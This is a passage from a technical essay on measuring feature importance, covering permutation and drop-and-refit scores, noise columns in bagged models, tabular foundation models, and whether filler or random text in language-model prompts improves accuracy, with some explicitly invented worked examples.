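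To explain this, Hooker and Mentch used a simpler case, in which the outcome is $x_1$ plus noise and $x_2$ is irrelevant but strongly correlated with $x_1$. The training points lie along the diagonal of a square, from low values of both features to high values of both. Shuffling spreads the points over the whole square. The corner where $x_1$ is high and $x_2$ is low has almost no training rows, so each tree's prediction there relies on rows from elsewhere. A tree that reaches the corner through splits on $x_1$ uses rows where both features are high, while one that reaches it through splits on $x_2$ uses rows where both are low. The forest averages the two kinds of tree, so its prediction depends on $x_2$ even though the outcome doesn't.

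Neural networks have a different problem. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on data from this simple case and found that the networks' predictions differed from one another much more away from the diagonal than near it. Much of a network's shuffling score can therefore come from predictions that the training data hardly determine.

### Remedies, and what they measure

Hooker and Mentch recommend four alternatives: a conditional draw, drop-and-refit, shuffling and refitting, or a conditional draw followed by refitting. In simulations with 200 rows, all four methods ranked the features in roughly the same order for every kind of model. The methods also gave the two correlated features less importance than before, since each could partly replace the other. In real data on hourly bike rentals, temperature looked important when Hooker and Mentch shuffled it, but quite unimportant when they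 also trained a new forest on the shuffled data.

Only the conditional draw without refitting keeps the model fixed, and it can give a much lower score than shuffling. In the table of flats, shuffling area raises the error of the rule area + rooms by 10 on average. Swapping areas only between flats with the same number of rooms raises it by 2, and dropping area and refitting raises it by 1. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, show that for squared error and the best possible predictors, a conditional draw always gives exactly twice the drop-and-refit score, as it does here.

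A good conditional draw is hard to make. Borgonovo and colleagues show that shuffling residuals can produce values outside the feature's range. To avoid this, they convert each feature to a normal scale before shuffling and convert the results back, which is exact if the features are jointly normal on that scale. Shuffled residuals can also have the wrong spread, as with semi-knockoffs. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the errors cancel in the average, so the overall score is right but the scores for single cases are wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore estimate the feature's whole conditional distribution.

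Replacing related features together is another way to avoid odd combinations. In the bike data, Wang and colleagues found that temperature, humidity and season jointly had far more effect on the model's daytime predictions than the sum of their separate scores suggested. Temperature and season largely determine each other, so replacing one while keeping the other hardly changes the predictions.

### When unrealistic inputs are appropriate

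If the question is what the function computes, there is no reason to exclude the unrealistic inputs that shuffling creates merely because they are rare. In Hooker and Mentch's simple case, the forest splits on the irrelevant feature, and its output depends on that feature in the corners that contain no data. The shuffling score correctly reflects the forest's use of the feature, though it is misleading about the feature's relation to the outcome. Raskutti and colleagues' definition explicitly covers these inputs, and their proof that the average of two copies of a feature uses both copies relies on one such input. Even Borgonovo and colleagues, who call unrestricted permutation flawed, note that the output change it produces is zero only if the model doesn't depend on the feature.

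Conditional draws lack this property. Wang and colleagues consider the rule $f(x) = x_1$, where $x_1$ has variance 1 and a correlation of $\rho$ with another feature. The output change is 2 under shuffling and

$$2(1 - \rho^2)$$

under a conditional draw. At a correlation of 0.99 the conditional score is only 0.04, although the rule uses nothing except $x_1$. As they explain, a score of zero for a given case can mean that the model ignores the feature there, that the other features determine its value, or that all its plausible values lead to the same output. Only the first of these would reassure someone who wanted to be sure that the model doesn't use the feature.

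A model may also later receive inputs that never occurred in its training data. Suppose a heating system has two thermometers in the same room, which have always agreed. If the first one breaks, a controller that averages the two readings is affected, but one that reads only the second is not. An engineer choosing between these controllers needs to know what happens when the readings differ, and a conditional draw would never make them differ. Shuffling would, but it is only a rough test, since a broken thermometer might instead get stuck at one value. The engineer could test that case directly.

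This defence has limits. A hospital's model will never be given a shuffled record of a pregnant man in practice, so a large error on that record has little practical importance. A neural network's behaviour far from its training data may also change if someone retrains it with different random starting weights. The score would then be correct for the original network but not for the retrained one.

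### Whether training removes useless features

Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that trained models roughly ignore noise features, so the features a model uses are mostly the ones that carry information. If the noise in the outcome is independent of the features and no feature is an exact function of the others, the best possible predictor uses a feature exactly when it has information about the outcome that the other features lack. Training brings a model closer to that predictor, so the model should gradually stop using noise features. They conclude that shuffling can detect conditional dependence, whereas Ewald and colleagues associate shuffling with dependence that ignores the other features.

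In their main simulation, they trained boosted trees, which correct their errors step by step, on 5,000 rows. The outcome depended on five of ten features, and neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.6. Shuffling a noise feature gave it an importance of about zero. They got the same result when they added a noise feature to the bike data and made it correlated with the real features. These scores are evidence that the models hardly used the noise features, because the noise was correlated with other features. For independent noise, a score near zero would have been guaranteed in any case.

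The evidence is weaker for harder problems. Their simulated outcome had no noise term, and the correlations were moderate. Hooker and Mentch's forests used an irrelevant feature when trained on 200 rows with a correlation of 0.9. Ewald and colleagues' linear model used two nearly identical features that were unrelated to the outcome. For trained models, Reyero Lobo and colleagues' proof assumes that the model learns to ignore noise features. They also know of no fully valid significance test for shuffling scores, so it is hard to judge whether a small positive score is due to chance.

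Raskutti and colleagues applied shuffling directly to the true response functions in their simulations, so no trained model was involved. When the function averaged two nearly identical inputs, shuffling gave both high importance, even though neither had much information that the other lacked. This dependence on both inputs can't be a training error, and a model that learned the function perfectly would have it too.

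### Tabular foundation models

The newest models for tables make the distinction between training and prediction less clear. A *tabular foundation model* is a neural network already trained on other tables. Given rows from a new table with known outcomes as context, it predicts the outcomes of the remaining rows without changing its weights. For such a model, "refitting without a feature" means deleting that feature's column from both the context and the rows to be predicted.

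In *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026) tested whether these models give accurate importance scores. They compared two, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, with three kinds of boosted trees and a penalised linear model. They simulated 48 combinations of sample size (200 or 1,000 rows), number of features (10 or 50), correlation (three levels) and response type (four), repeating each 50 times. Because they designed the data, they could calculate each feature's true importance in the population.

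The table shows how well the drop-and-refit scores ranked the features, as an average correlation between the estimated and true rankings.

| Type of response | Foundation models | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear | 0.81–0.82 | 0.74–0.78 |
| Only interactions between features | 0.73–0.75 | 0.65–0.71 |

The foundation models also predicted better than the boosted trees for every type of response. This fits the excess-error identity, since the scores can be off by less when a model is closer to the best possible predictor. But the foundation models weren't consistently better at identifying which features had any unique information. In the setting with 1,000 rows, 50 features, a correlation of 0.9 and a response that depended only on interactions, TabPFN-3 identified about 67% of these features and TabICLv2 57%, compared with an average of 75% for the boosted trees.

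Foundation models had their clearest advantage when Yasenov and Adams-Cohen scored each feature by how well it predicted on its own. Part of that advantage may come from the boosted trees overfitting, since they kept the settings chosen for the full table even when they had only one feature. The data were quite clean, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 4, so the results provide little evidence about the noisy conditions in which random columns help most.

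Yasenov and Adams-Cohen point out that a score can accurately describe how much a model relies on a feature without reflecting the feature's value in the population. Their study measures only how well the scores recover the population value. If a table contained two copies of a feature, a good drop-and-refit score would be close to zero for both, whichever copy the network used. To find out which, we could shuffle one copy only in the rows to be predicted and leave the context rows unchanged.

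## Language models: does the content of the text help?

People often add text to a language model's prompt, such as a page from a manual or a few solved problems. If accuracy falls when we delete that text, this doesn't prove that the model was using the information in it, because deletion also shortens the prompt, changes the position of the remaining text, and removes a sample of the expected format. Any of these changes could affect accuracy by itself.

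### Splitting the gain

Suppose a model answers 60% of customers' questions correctly with no added text, 74% with the relevant manual page, and 66% with a random passage of the same length in the same place. (These figures are invented.) With $A$ for accuracy,

$$\underbrace{A_{\text{real}} - A_{\text{none}}}_{\text{total gain: }14} = \underbrace{A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{none}}}_{\text{any text: }6} + \underbrace{A_{\text{real}} - A_{\text{random}}}_{\text{content: }8}.$$

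Someone who only deleted the page would attribute all 14 points to its content. If the random passage had lowered accuracy to 55%, the 14 points would consist of −5 from adding a random passage and 19 from the page's content, so deletion would understate how useful the content is.

What counts as "content" depends on the substitute:

| Substitute | What it keeps | What a gain over it shows |
|---|---|---|
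| Unrelated text of equal length | Length and position | The topic, facts or format of the real text help |
| The real text with its words shuffled | Length, position and vocabulary | The order of the words helps |
| The right format with random content | Length, position and layout | The particular content helps |

### Solved examples with random answers

Putting a few solved examples in the prompt usually helped the language models of the early 2020s perform better. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested whether the answers in the examples had to be right. They used six models, ranging from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, and 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions. Each prompt normally contained 16 examples. Replacing the correct answers with random ones from the same set of labels lowered performance by 0 to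 5 percentage points, averaging 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

Other substitutes usually lowered performance more. Replacing the example questions with sentences from an unrelated source lowered it by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups tested. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. When the prompt contained only the questions or only the labels, performance was about the same as with no examples, or worse. For one model with extra training on prompts that contained examples, random sentences paired with random labels kept 95% of the gain in classification, so nearly all of the gain came from the format and the list of possible labels.

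Results with random labels don't show that models ignore which answer goes with which question. Random labels follow no rule that a model could learn, so it may fall back on what it already knows about, say, positive and negative reviews. With two possible labels, about half of the random ones are right by chance. Consistently swapped labels are a better test of whether a model can learn from the pairing, because they follow a rule that contradicts its prior knowledge. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), all the models learned to give swapped answers, for example "non-hate" for hateful text. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that learning swapped labels took many more examples than adopting a persona.

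*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) separates the effect of an example's text from the effect of its label more cleanly. It keeps the example texts and their order fixed and swaps only two of the labels, so any shift in the model's answers towards the swapped labels must come from the labels.

How much the pairing matters also depends on training. *Watch and Learn* (2026) trained image-and-text models to work out an unstated rule from examples. After this training, shuffling the answers or images among the examples lowered their scores by 33 to 52 points, and deleting the examples lowered them by 42 to 63. Scores for the same model without this training fell much less. Unlike in Min and colleagues' experiments, most of the gain from the examples came from the correct pairing.

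Some newer models gain little from examples in the prompt, so there is little benefit to divide between the examples' content and their format. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), adding noise to worked solutions rarely hurt the Qwen2.5 models much on mathematics problems, apparently because they could solve the problems without the examples. *From Harm to Help* (2025) found that worked solutions made five reasoning models worse on difficult mathematics and science questions. Format still matters, though. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports that the labels in examples can override the meaning of the text to be classified. The effect was 52 to 87 points in two models given plain text, but 18 points in one of them when the prompt used that model's chat format.

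Length can also mislead researchers who look inside a model. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, measured how much solved examples changed the internal state of 12 models, then replaced the examples with random text of the same length. In the paper's table, the random text produced 11% to 79% as much change as the examples, although the abstract gives the lower figure as 40%. The examples raised accuracy by an average of 24 points on news topics and 3 on Ukrainian court decisions. Ovcharov didn't measure accuracy with the random text, so the results don't show how much of that gain came from the examples' content and how much from their length.

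### Random documents

In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) studied systems that look up documents and add them to the prompt. They tested four small models (Llama2, Falcon, MPT and Phi-2), all with about 7 billion parameters or fewer and compressed to 4-bit precision. They gave the models 10,000 questions from Google searches, each with the Wikipedia passage that contained the answer, and then added passages drawn at random from a collection of 21 million.

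When the answer passage came just before the question, adding four random passages raised MPT's accuracy from 21% to 29%. Llama2's accuracy fell from 56% to 49% with one random passage, then rose to 59% with 14. Falcon did worse with any number of random passages. In a more realistic test, Llama2 received four passages that a search program had retrieved, whether or not they contained the answer. Adding 15 random passages raised its accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%. Adding Reddit posts or strings of random words also helped, so the benefit didn't depend on information in the added text.

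In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) reproduced these results and looked for the cause. The original prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens (words or pieces of words), or the code NO-RES if the documents didn't contain one. The software cut off every answer after 15 tokens. Mazuryk and colleagues removed these restrictions one at a time, with the answer passage always present. The table shows accuracy with 0 and 14 random passages.

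| Set-up | Llama2: none → 14 | Llama3: none → 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt and limit | 60.9% → 61.0% | 14.6% → 67.9% |
| Chat format added | 9.1% → 22.9% | 67.5% → 35.2% |
| Limit raised to 100 tokens | 54.7% → 68.9% | 77.7% → 80.8% |
| Length request and NO-RES removed | 81.3% → 78.9% | 87.0% → 85.1% |

Without random passages, nearly three quarters of Llama3's outputs in the first row were placeholder text, such as a blank line to fill in, so its huge gain there had little to do with finding information. In the second row, the length limit cut off many outputs before they gave the answer. In the third, Llama2 without random passages often replied NO-RES even though the answer was in the prompt. Once the researchers had fixed these problems, random passages slightly lowered both models' accuracy.

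Mistral and Falcon3 also did slightly worse with random passages in the final set-up, and Qwen2.5 hardly changed. But with a different instruction, random passages raised Qwen2.5's score from 76.1% to 78.4%, so they can still help slightly. Mazuryk and colleagues tested the newer models only with the answer passage in the prompt, so their results don't show whether random text still helps when added to ordinary search results. Those models are also no longer current.

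### Filler text and repeated questions

The clearest evidence that uninformative text, or filler, can help comes from tests in which a model must answer without writing out any reasoning. According to *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler in such tests. By the end of 2025, some models did benefit. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 fairly easy competition problems. The model solved 45% without filler, 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the problem, 50% with dots, and 51% with meaningless Latin.

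On generated arithmetic problems, the models differed much more:

| Model | Problem only | Followed by counting to 100 | Problem stated 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% | 18.0% | 17.2% |

Repeating a problem adds no information, yet it helped four of these five models substantially. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found a similar benefit in 47 of 70 tests and no losses. Its explanation is that these models process text from left to right, so the first words of a prompt can't draw on later ones. When the prompt is repeated, every word in the second copy can draw on all of the first copy. Repetition doesn't always help. In one comparison in *PARTREP* (2026), repeating the whole prompt raised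 Llama 3.2's score from 54.1% to 54.8% but lowered Gemma 4's from 74.0% to 72.9%.

The position of filler matters for a related reason. Only filler that comes after a question gives the network extra steps to process the question before answering. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), filler after the question raised Kimi K2's accuracy from 27.3% to 35.6% and DeepSeek V3's from 21.1% to 24.1% on problems that required adding two recalled numbers. Filler before the question gave no improvement. Two passages of the same length can therefore have different effects because of their position alone.

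The kind of filler can matter too. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) added strings of symbols to mathematics problems. Slashes raised one Qwen2.5 model's accuracy from 72.4% to 75.0%, while question marks lowered it to 69.6%. Both results with filler are the best from several lengths, so the gain is probably overstated.

Some methods add trained numerical vectors, rather than words, to the prompt. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) replaced the trained vectors with random ones in three such methods. On 500 mathematics problems, accuracy stayed the same for one method and fell by 1.1 and 1.5 points for the other two. The specific trained values therefore contributed little to accuracy.

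When a model is allowed to reason before it answers, it can write its own intermediate steps, so extra space should matter less. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* found that repetition had a neutral to slightly positive effect when models could reason. Irrelevant text can still have an effect, because *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that it makes models reason more briefly. Their reasoning was still shortened when they were asked for more effort.

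### Three-way comparisons

Few studies measure accuracy with no added text, with a substitute and with the real text, as the split requires. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (Huang, 2026) does so for 56 data-analysis tasks and nine model configurations. The real text was a guide that a language model had written for each type of task. The substitute was a guide to office supplies with the same layout and almost the same length. Accuracy was 68.3% with no guide, 66.9% with the office-supplies guide and 67.5% with the real guide.

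*The Copy Ceiling* (O'Hare, 2026) tested its author's own system, which adds notes from a knowledge base to the prompt. The test replaced those notes with notes on other subjects from the same knowledge base, and a model graded the answers to 57 questions on a scale from 0 to 5. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) replaced a set of attempted solutions to the problem with solutions to unrelated problems.

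| Added text | Any text: substitute minus nothing | Content: real text minus substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Guides to data analysis | −1.4 points (−3.4 to +0.6) | +0.6 points (−2.2 to +3.4) |
| Notes from a knowledge base | +0.63 on the 0–5 scale | +0.15 (−0.13 to +0.45) |
| Attempted solutions | −16.4 points (−24.1 to −9.1) | +4.5 points (−1.8 to +11.8) |

The intervals for content all include zero, but they also include effects large enough to be useful. Deletion alone would have been misleading in the last two cases. It would have made the notes seem very valuable, although notes on the wrong subject gave most of the same benefit. The attempted solutions would have seemed harmful, but they did no worse than unrelated solutions and perhaps better.

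However, the substitutes contained some relevant or harmful content. O'Hare's irrelevant notes contained 29% of the key terms on average, compared with 86% for the real notes, and this overlap may make the real content look less valuable than it is. In the test with attempted solutions, 104 of the 192 wrong answers the model gave with the substitute matched an answer to one of the unrelated problems. The model was probably copying those answers, so part of the 16-point loss reflects the substitute's content and not just its length.

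A passage's content matters when it includes an answer the model doesn't know. In Cuconasu and colleagues' tests, Llama2 answered 11% of the questions correctly without a passage and 56% when given the passage containing the answer. That improvement is far larger than any gain from random passages.

For models available in 2025 and 2026, the effect of uninformative text ranges from a large gain to a large loss, depending on the model and set-up. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so anyone who wants to know whether a passage's content helps such a model will have to run the comparison on that model.

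### Where the analogy with noise columns breaks down

Noise columns help bagging by changing the rule that training produces. Adding text to a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so regularisation during training can't explain the benefit. It must come from how the trained model processes the longer prompt, for example because the filler provides extra steps or changes the format of the model's answers.

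The benefit of filler is consistent with the earlier result that shuffling independent noise doesn't change a fixed model's expected accuracy. That result compares one random value with another, and it holds for passages too. Two passages drawn at random from the same source, without looking at the question or answer, give the same expected accuracy. Filler helps only in comparison with no passage. We can make that comparison because a prompt can leave the passage out, whereas a fixed model of a table usually needs a value in every column.

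A more serious difference is that researchers have not agreed on a distribution from which to draw substitute passages. For a column in a table, the right substitute is a draw from the column's distribution given the other features. But a search program may return the same passage every time for a given question. The passage's distribution given the question then contains only that passage, so a correct draw would be identical to the original and the comparison would be uninformative. Researchers have to draw from a wider collection, and their choice of collection can decide the result.

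The measured benefit of a passage's content can depend heavily on the filler it is compared with. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026), a small Qwen2.5 model scored 59.1% on a general knowledge test with no filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, and 36.0% with the same amount of blank space. If a real passage of that length brought the score to 62%, its content would get credit for 4.5 points when compared with neutral text and 26 points when compared with blank space.

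Making the substitute more like the real text doesn't make it neutral. In another of Liu's tests, the model had to find a code number in a long prompt. Neutral text barely lowered accuracy, even at 32,000 tokens. Statements with the same wording as the one containing the code lowered it to between 11% and 21%, mainly because some of them gave a different code for the same item. Hiding the filler from the model while keeping the other words in their original positions wasn't neutral either. At 32,000 tokens, it lowered accuracy by 46 points, whereas leaving the same filler visible didn't lower it at all.

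A narrower question that can have a well-defined answer is whether a search program picks better manual pages than chance. For each customer question, we draw 99 other pages at random from the same manual, which gives 99 alternative sets with one page per question. If the program's set gives higher accuracy than all of them, the p-value is 1/100, as for a column that beats 99 substitutes. That would be good evidence that the program picks useful pages from this manual, though another page on the same subject might have worked just as well.

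## Should predictive improvement count as importance in an explanation?

When deleting a column from a table or a page from a prompt makes a model less accurate, people naturally cite the deleted item to explain the accuracy. The argument for doing so is short:

1. An explanation of a model's accuracy should cite whatever the accuracy depends on.
2. If a model predicts better with a feature than without it, its accuracy depends on including that feature.
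3. So the feature belongs in the explanation, and in that sense it is important.

### What the accuracy depends on

Noise columns show that the second premise is ambiguous. Suppose bagging predicts better with 50 random columns than without them. Replacing them with 50 new random columns and retraining leaves the expected error unchanged, so the accuracy depends on having columns of this kind but not on which ones.

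Something can be part of an explanation even if it is replaceable. If a beer mat under one leg keeps a table steady, the mat explains why the table doesn't wobble, even though any mat of the same thickness would have worked. The mat works because of its thickness, so the brewery's name printed on it is irrelevant. Similarly, the random columns help explain why the bagged model is accurate, and retraining without them would produce a worse model. They help by competing with the real features for splits, although their values contain no information about the outcome.

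So the argument supports a claim about how the training went, but not the claim that the feature carries information about the outcome, which is what most readers will take "important" to mean.

The same ambiguity arises without any noise columns. Raskutti and colleagues describe experiments in which biologists suppress one gene in a cell and a model predicts how the activity of the other genes will change. Suppressing any gene can disturb a cell. A model that learned only this shared disturbance would appear to predict well, but its accuracy would depend on whether a gene was suppressed, not on which one. A fairer baseline is the best prediction that ignores which gene was suppressed.

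Mentch and Zhou grant that predictive improvement seems a natural proxy for importance, but they think noise features should hardly ever count as important in practice. Their preference for the term "essential" seems right when scientists argue that a feature must be collected. An engineer who only wants better predictions is an exception, because it makes no difference to them why the features help.

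### Breiman's view

The best-known defence of tying importance to accuracy is Breiman's (2001) *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*. Breiman argued that statisticians relied too much on simple models of how data arise, and should instead build the most accurate model they can, then extract information from it. In a reply to critics printed with the paper, Breiman wrote, "My definition of variable importance is based on prediction." On this view, a variable might count as important if deleting it seriously reduces accuracy.

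Breiman used data on 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 features for each patient. Predicting survival for everyone gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression lowered it to 17.4% and a random forest to 12.3%, and the two methods identified different features as important. Breiman trusted the forest's choice because the forest predicted better. Logistic regression had barely improved on the baseline, so there was little reason to trust its results about individual features.

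This easily overlooked condition on accuracy deals with part of the noise problem. In Mentch and Zhou's simulations with a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 0.01, all the bagged models predicted worse than a constant, so Breiman would not have trusted them about any feature. At an SNR of 0.14, most of the plotted models score between 1.10 and 1.14, only slightly better than the score of about 1.15 that a constant would get. But Mentch and Zhou also found that noise columns correlated with the real features could help at considerably higher SNRs, where the models are useful. Checking that a model beats a constant is therefore sensible but not sufficient.

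Breiman didn't regard the definition as final. In his reply, he acknowledged that importance has no satisfactory theoretical definition, and that deleting a variable fails as a test of importance when two variables are highly correlated, because removing either one alone doesn't make the model's predictions worse.

### Different questions about the same feature

The statistician Brad Efron, commenting on Breiman's paper, objected that prediction alone is only occasionally enough. A post office needs only a method that reads handwritten addresses correctly, but Efron had in mind the study of the hepatitis patients by the Stanford researcher Peter Gregory, who also wanted to understand the disease.

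Raskutti and colleagues take the more general position that no single definition of importance is correct, because people ask separate questions about a feature. Someone who only wants predictions may call a feature irrelevant if removing it doesn't raise the error. A scientist may ask whether the response function changes with the feature, and someone studying causes may ask whether intervening on it has any effect.

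That is a reasonable position, but their definitions leave out the one effect noise columns have, which is to help a training run. Like intrinsic importance, their measure of predictive relevance compares the best rules with and without the feature, so an independent random column scores zero. It is also legitimate to ask which columns a particular training run benefited from, and answering that requires an extrinsic measure, such as a drop-and-refit score.

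### An axiom that gives noise features zero

Reyero Lobo and colleagues allow many measures of importance but propose one requirement for all of them. If $\psi(j, P)$ is the importance of feature $j$ in a population $P$, then

$$\psi(j, P) = 0 \quad\text{if and only if}\quad X_j \perp Y \mid X_{-j}.$$

The *minimal axiom* requires a score of zero for every noise feature and a nonzero score for every feature with information of its own. It is called minimal because it leaves open how large the nonzero scores should be.

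The axiom is about the population, not about a score computed from a trained model. Reyero Lobo and colleagues treat the model as a stand-in for the process that produced the data, so they would count a noise column's positive score in bagging as an estimation error. That makes sense for their stated goal of scientific discovery. But the engineer is asking about the model, so this view gives the engineer no reason to stop calling the columns important.

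The requirement is also less minimal than its name suggests, because drop-and-refit with squared error violates it for features that affect only the spread of the outcome, such as the choice of bus line. Reyero Lobo and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the noise in the outcome is independent of the features. They also suggest removing duplicate features beforehand.

### When features overlap

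The main objection to explaining a model by its essential features is that the model may have none. If two features are exact copies of each other and together carry all the information in a table, neither is essential, so an explanation that cites only essential features would be empty.

Breiman's hepatitis data come close to this. Features 12 and 17 stood out in the forest's importance scores. A forest trained on either one alone had an error rate of 14.3%, so either feature provides about three quarters of the full forest's improvement over the baseline (6.3 of 8.3 percentage points). Training on both did not lower the error rate further.

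Overlap can also make a selection look arbitrary. Diaconis and Efron had earlier repeated a selection procedure on 500 resampled versions of these data. None of the four features in the original selection appeared in more than 60% of the samples, so they concluded that nobody should take the selection too seriously. Breiman replied that features 12 and 17 can substitute for each other, so a procedure that picks one tends to omit the other. At least one of them appeared in seven of the ten samples that Diaconis and Efron had listed. Efron answered that at least one appeared in 60% of all the samples, hardly more than the 59% for feature 19 alone. The forest's error rates are therefore better evidence of the overlap than the selection counts.

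Less extreme overlap shrinks the scores without making them zero. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, call this *correlation distortion*. For a linear relationship and the best possible rules, the drop-and-refit score is

$$\beta_j^2 \times \mathbb{E}\bigl[(X_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j \mid X_{-j}])^2\bigr],$$

the squared weight times the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. They accept that a score of zero for an exact copy is technically correct, but worry that users will conclude that the outcome has nothing to do with the feature.

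Whether the shrinkage is a fault depends on what the score is for. Reyero Lobo and colleagues give the example of house prices, where floor area and the number of rooms provide overlapping information. Someone interested in each feature's unique contribution should want both to score lower, but someone who wants to know which features are useful predictors should not.

### Scoring groups, and correcting for correlation

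The following table compares the proposed remedies on one example. Two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, are normally distributed with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The outcome is $X_1$ plus noise, so $X_2$ is a noise feature. The scores are population values, so they have no estimation error.

| Measure | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Drop-and-refit | 0.19 | 0 |
| Drop-and-refit for the pair | 1 (joint score) | 1 (joint score) |
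| Normalised drop-and-refit | 1 | 0 |
| Decorrelated drop-and-refit | 1 | 0 |
| Disentangled importance | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Dropping both features together recovers the full signal of 1. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest building such groups by starting with the feature of interest, then repeatedly adding the remaining feature most correlated with the group and computing the group's score. A plot of the scores shows how much of the feature's apparent unimportance is due to its correlation with other features.

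The drawback of scoring variables as a group is that the score doesn't reveal what each member contributes. *Remembering Leo Breiman* lists being part of an important, mutually predictable set as one sense in which a variable can be important. By that standard, the neighbour's umbrella is an important predictor of rain because it is in the same set as the forecast. A group's score also can't fall as the group grows, at least in the population, so a large enough group always looks important.

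Verdinelli and Wasserman's normalised score divides the drop-and-refit score by the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict, here 0.19/0.19 = 1. For a linear relationship, this gives the feature's squared weight at any correlation below 1. But it no longer measures how much accuracy the feature adds. At a correlation of 0.99, $X_1$ would still score 1, although dropping it would raise the squared error by only 0.02.

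The decorrelated score is what the normalised score would be if the feature were independent of the others but the outcome still depended on all of them in the same way. It removes the distortion from correlation even when the relationships are nonlinear. However, like shuffling, it requires predictions for combinations of values that rarely or never occur. In one simulation, the outcome was $5W$ plus noise, and another feature was approximately $3W^2$. The estimated decorrelated score for $W$ was far too small because the data contained almost none of the combinations needed to estimate it. If one feature is an exact copy of another, the data can't determine the score at all.

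Verdinelli and Wasserman call correcting for correlation a "Faustian bargain" and recommend the normalised score. In practice, neither version of the score protects against noise columns. The estimates measure how much predictions differ, not how much closer they come to the outcome, so a noise column that changes the predictions of bagged trees gets a positive score even if it makes those predictions worse.

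**Disentangling.** Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, convert the features into independent hidden ones, score those, and pass the credit back. For linear relationships between normal features, this reproduces a classical way of dividing up the explained variance. In the example above, we can write

$$X_1 = 0.85\,Z_1 + 0.53\,Z_2, \qquad X_2 = 0.53\,Z_1 + 0.85\,Z_2,$$

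with $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ independent. The signal is $X_1$, so $Z_1$ accounts for $0.85^2 = 0.72$ of it and $Z_2$ for $0.53^2 = 0.28$. Each feature then receives credit in proportion to how much of its own variance comes from each hidden feature. $X_1$ gets $0.72 \times 0.72 + 0.28 \times 0.28 = 0.60$, and $X_2$ gets $0.28 \times 0.72 + 0.72 \times 0.28 = 0.40$.

A noise feature therefore gets 40% of the credit, which violates the minimal axiom. Du and colleagues intend this because they want to describe which measurements carry the predictive signal, including signal that several measurements share. They warn that a high score doesn't mean a feature is indispensable.

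The scores also depend on how one constructs the hidden features. The classical formula gives two near-copies about half the credit each. Du and colleagues use different hidden features in their example with exact copies, and each copy gets full credit. They acknowledge that changing the construction changes what the score measures, so anyone who reports such scores should also report the construction.

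Scoring groups of features seems the best of these replies for most explanations. The result is easy to state and check. For example, the hepatitis model needs feature 12 or feature 17, but not both. This explanation is informative even though neither feature is essential.

### Should a hospital buy the new blood test?

Suppose a hospital uses bagged trees to predict which surgical patients will develop an infection. A company offers a blood test for 30 euros per patient, or 300,000 euros a year for 10,000 patients. The hospital tries the test on past patients, with these error rates (all the figures are invented):

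| Model | Without the test | With a random substitute | With the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 20.0% | 19.7% | 19.6% |
| The same model after tuning | 19.5% | 19.5% | 19.4% |

The company can truthfully say that its test lowers the current model's error by 0.4 percentage points. If the hospital measured this on 40,000 patients, and the models with and without the test disagree on 4% of them, the standard error is 0.1 points and the improvement is highly statistically significant. The improvement amounts to 40 fewer wrong predictions a year, at a cost of 7,500 euros for each one prevented.

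But adding a column of random numbers costs nothing and achieves 0.3 of the 0.4 points. Tuning the model also costs almost nothing, and it lowers the error by more than buying the test would. The test itself contributes about 0.1 points, or ten predictions a year at 30,000 euros each. With the same standard error, the 95% interval for that contribution runs from about −0.1 to 0.3 points, so even this small gain is uncertain.

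This comparison is fair only if the substitute is a good conditional draw. Tuning first is simpler, and it is worth doing anyway.

The hospital needs to know how large the test's benefit is, but the minimal axiom only separates zero importance from nonzero importance. Mentch and Zhou similarly note that a statistically significant gain in accuracy can be too small to justify the cost of collecting the feature. If a wrong prediction costs the hospital 5,000 euros on average, even the advertised 40 fewer errors would save only 200,000 euros, less than the price of the test. If it costs 50,000 euros, ten fewer errors would save 500,000 euros and the test would be worth buying, provided that the 0.1-point gain is real. Missed infections and false alarms probably have very different costs, so the hospital should count them separately.

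Du and colleagues' scores would be a poor guide here. If the new test closely tracked a marker the hospital already measures, it could get much of that marker's credit while adding almost nothing to the predictions. Du and colleagues themselves recommend measures of added value, such as drop-and-refit, for deciding what to acquire.

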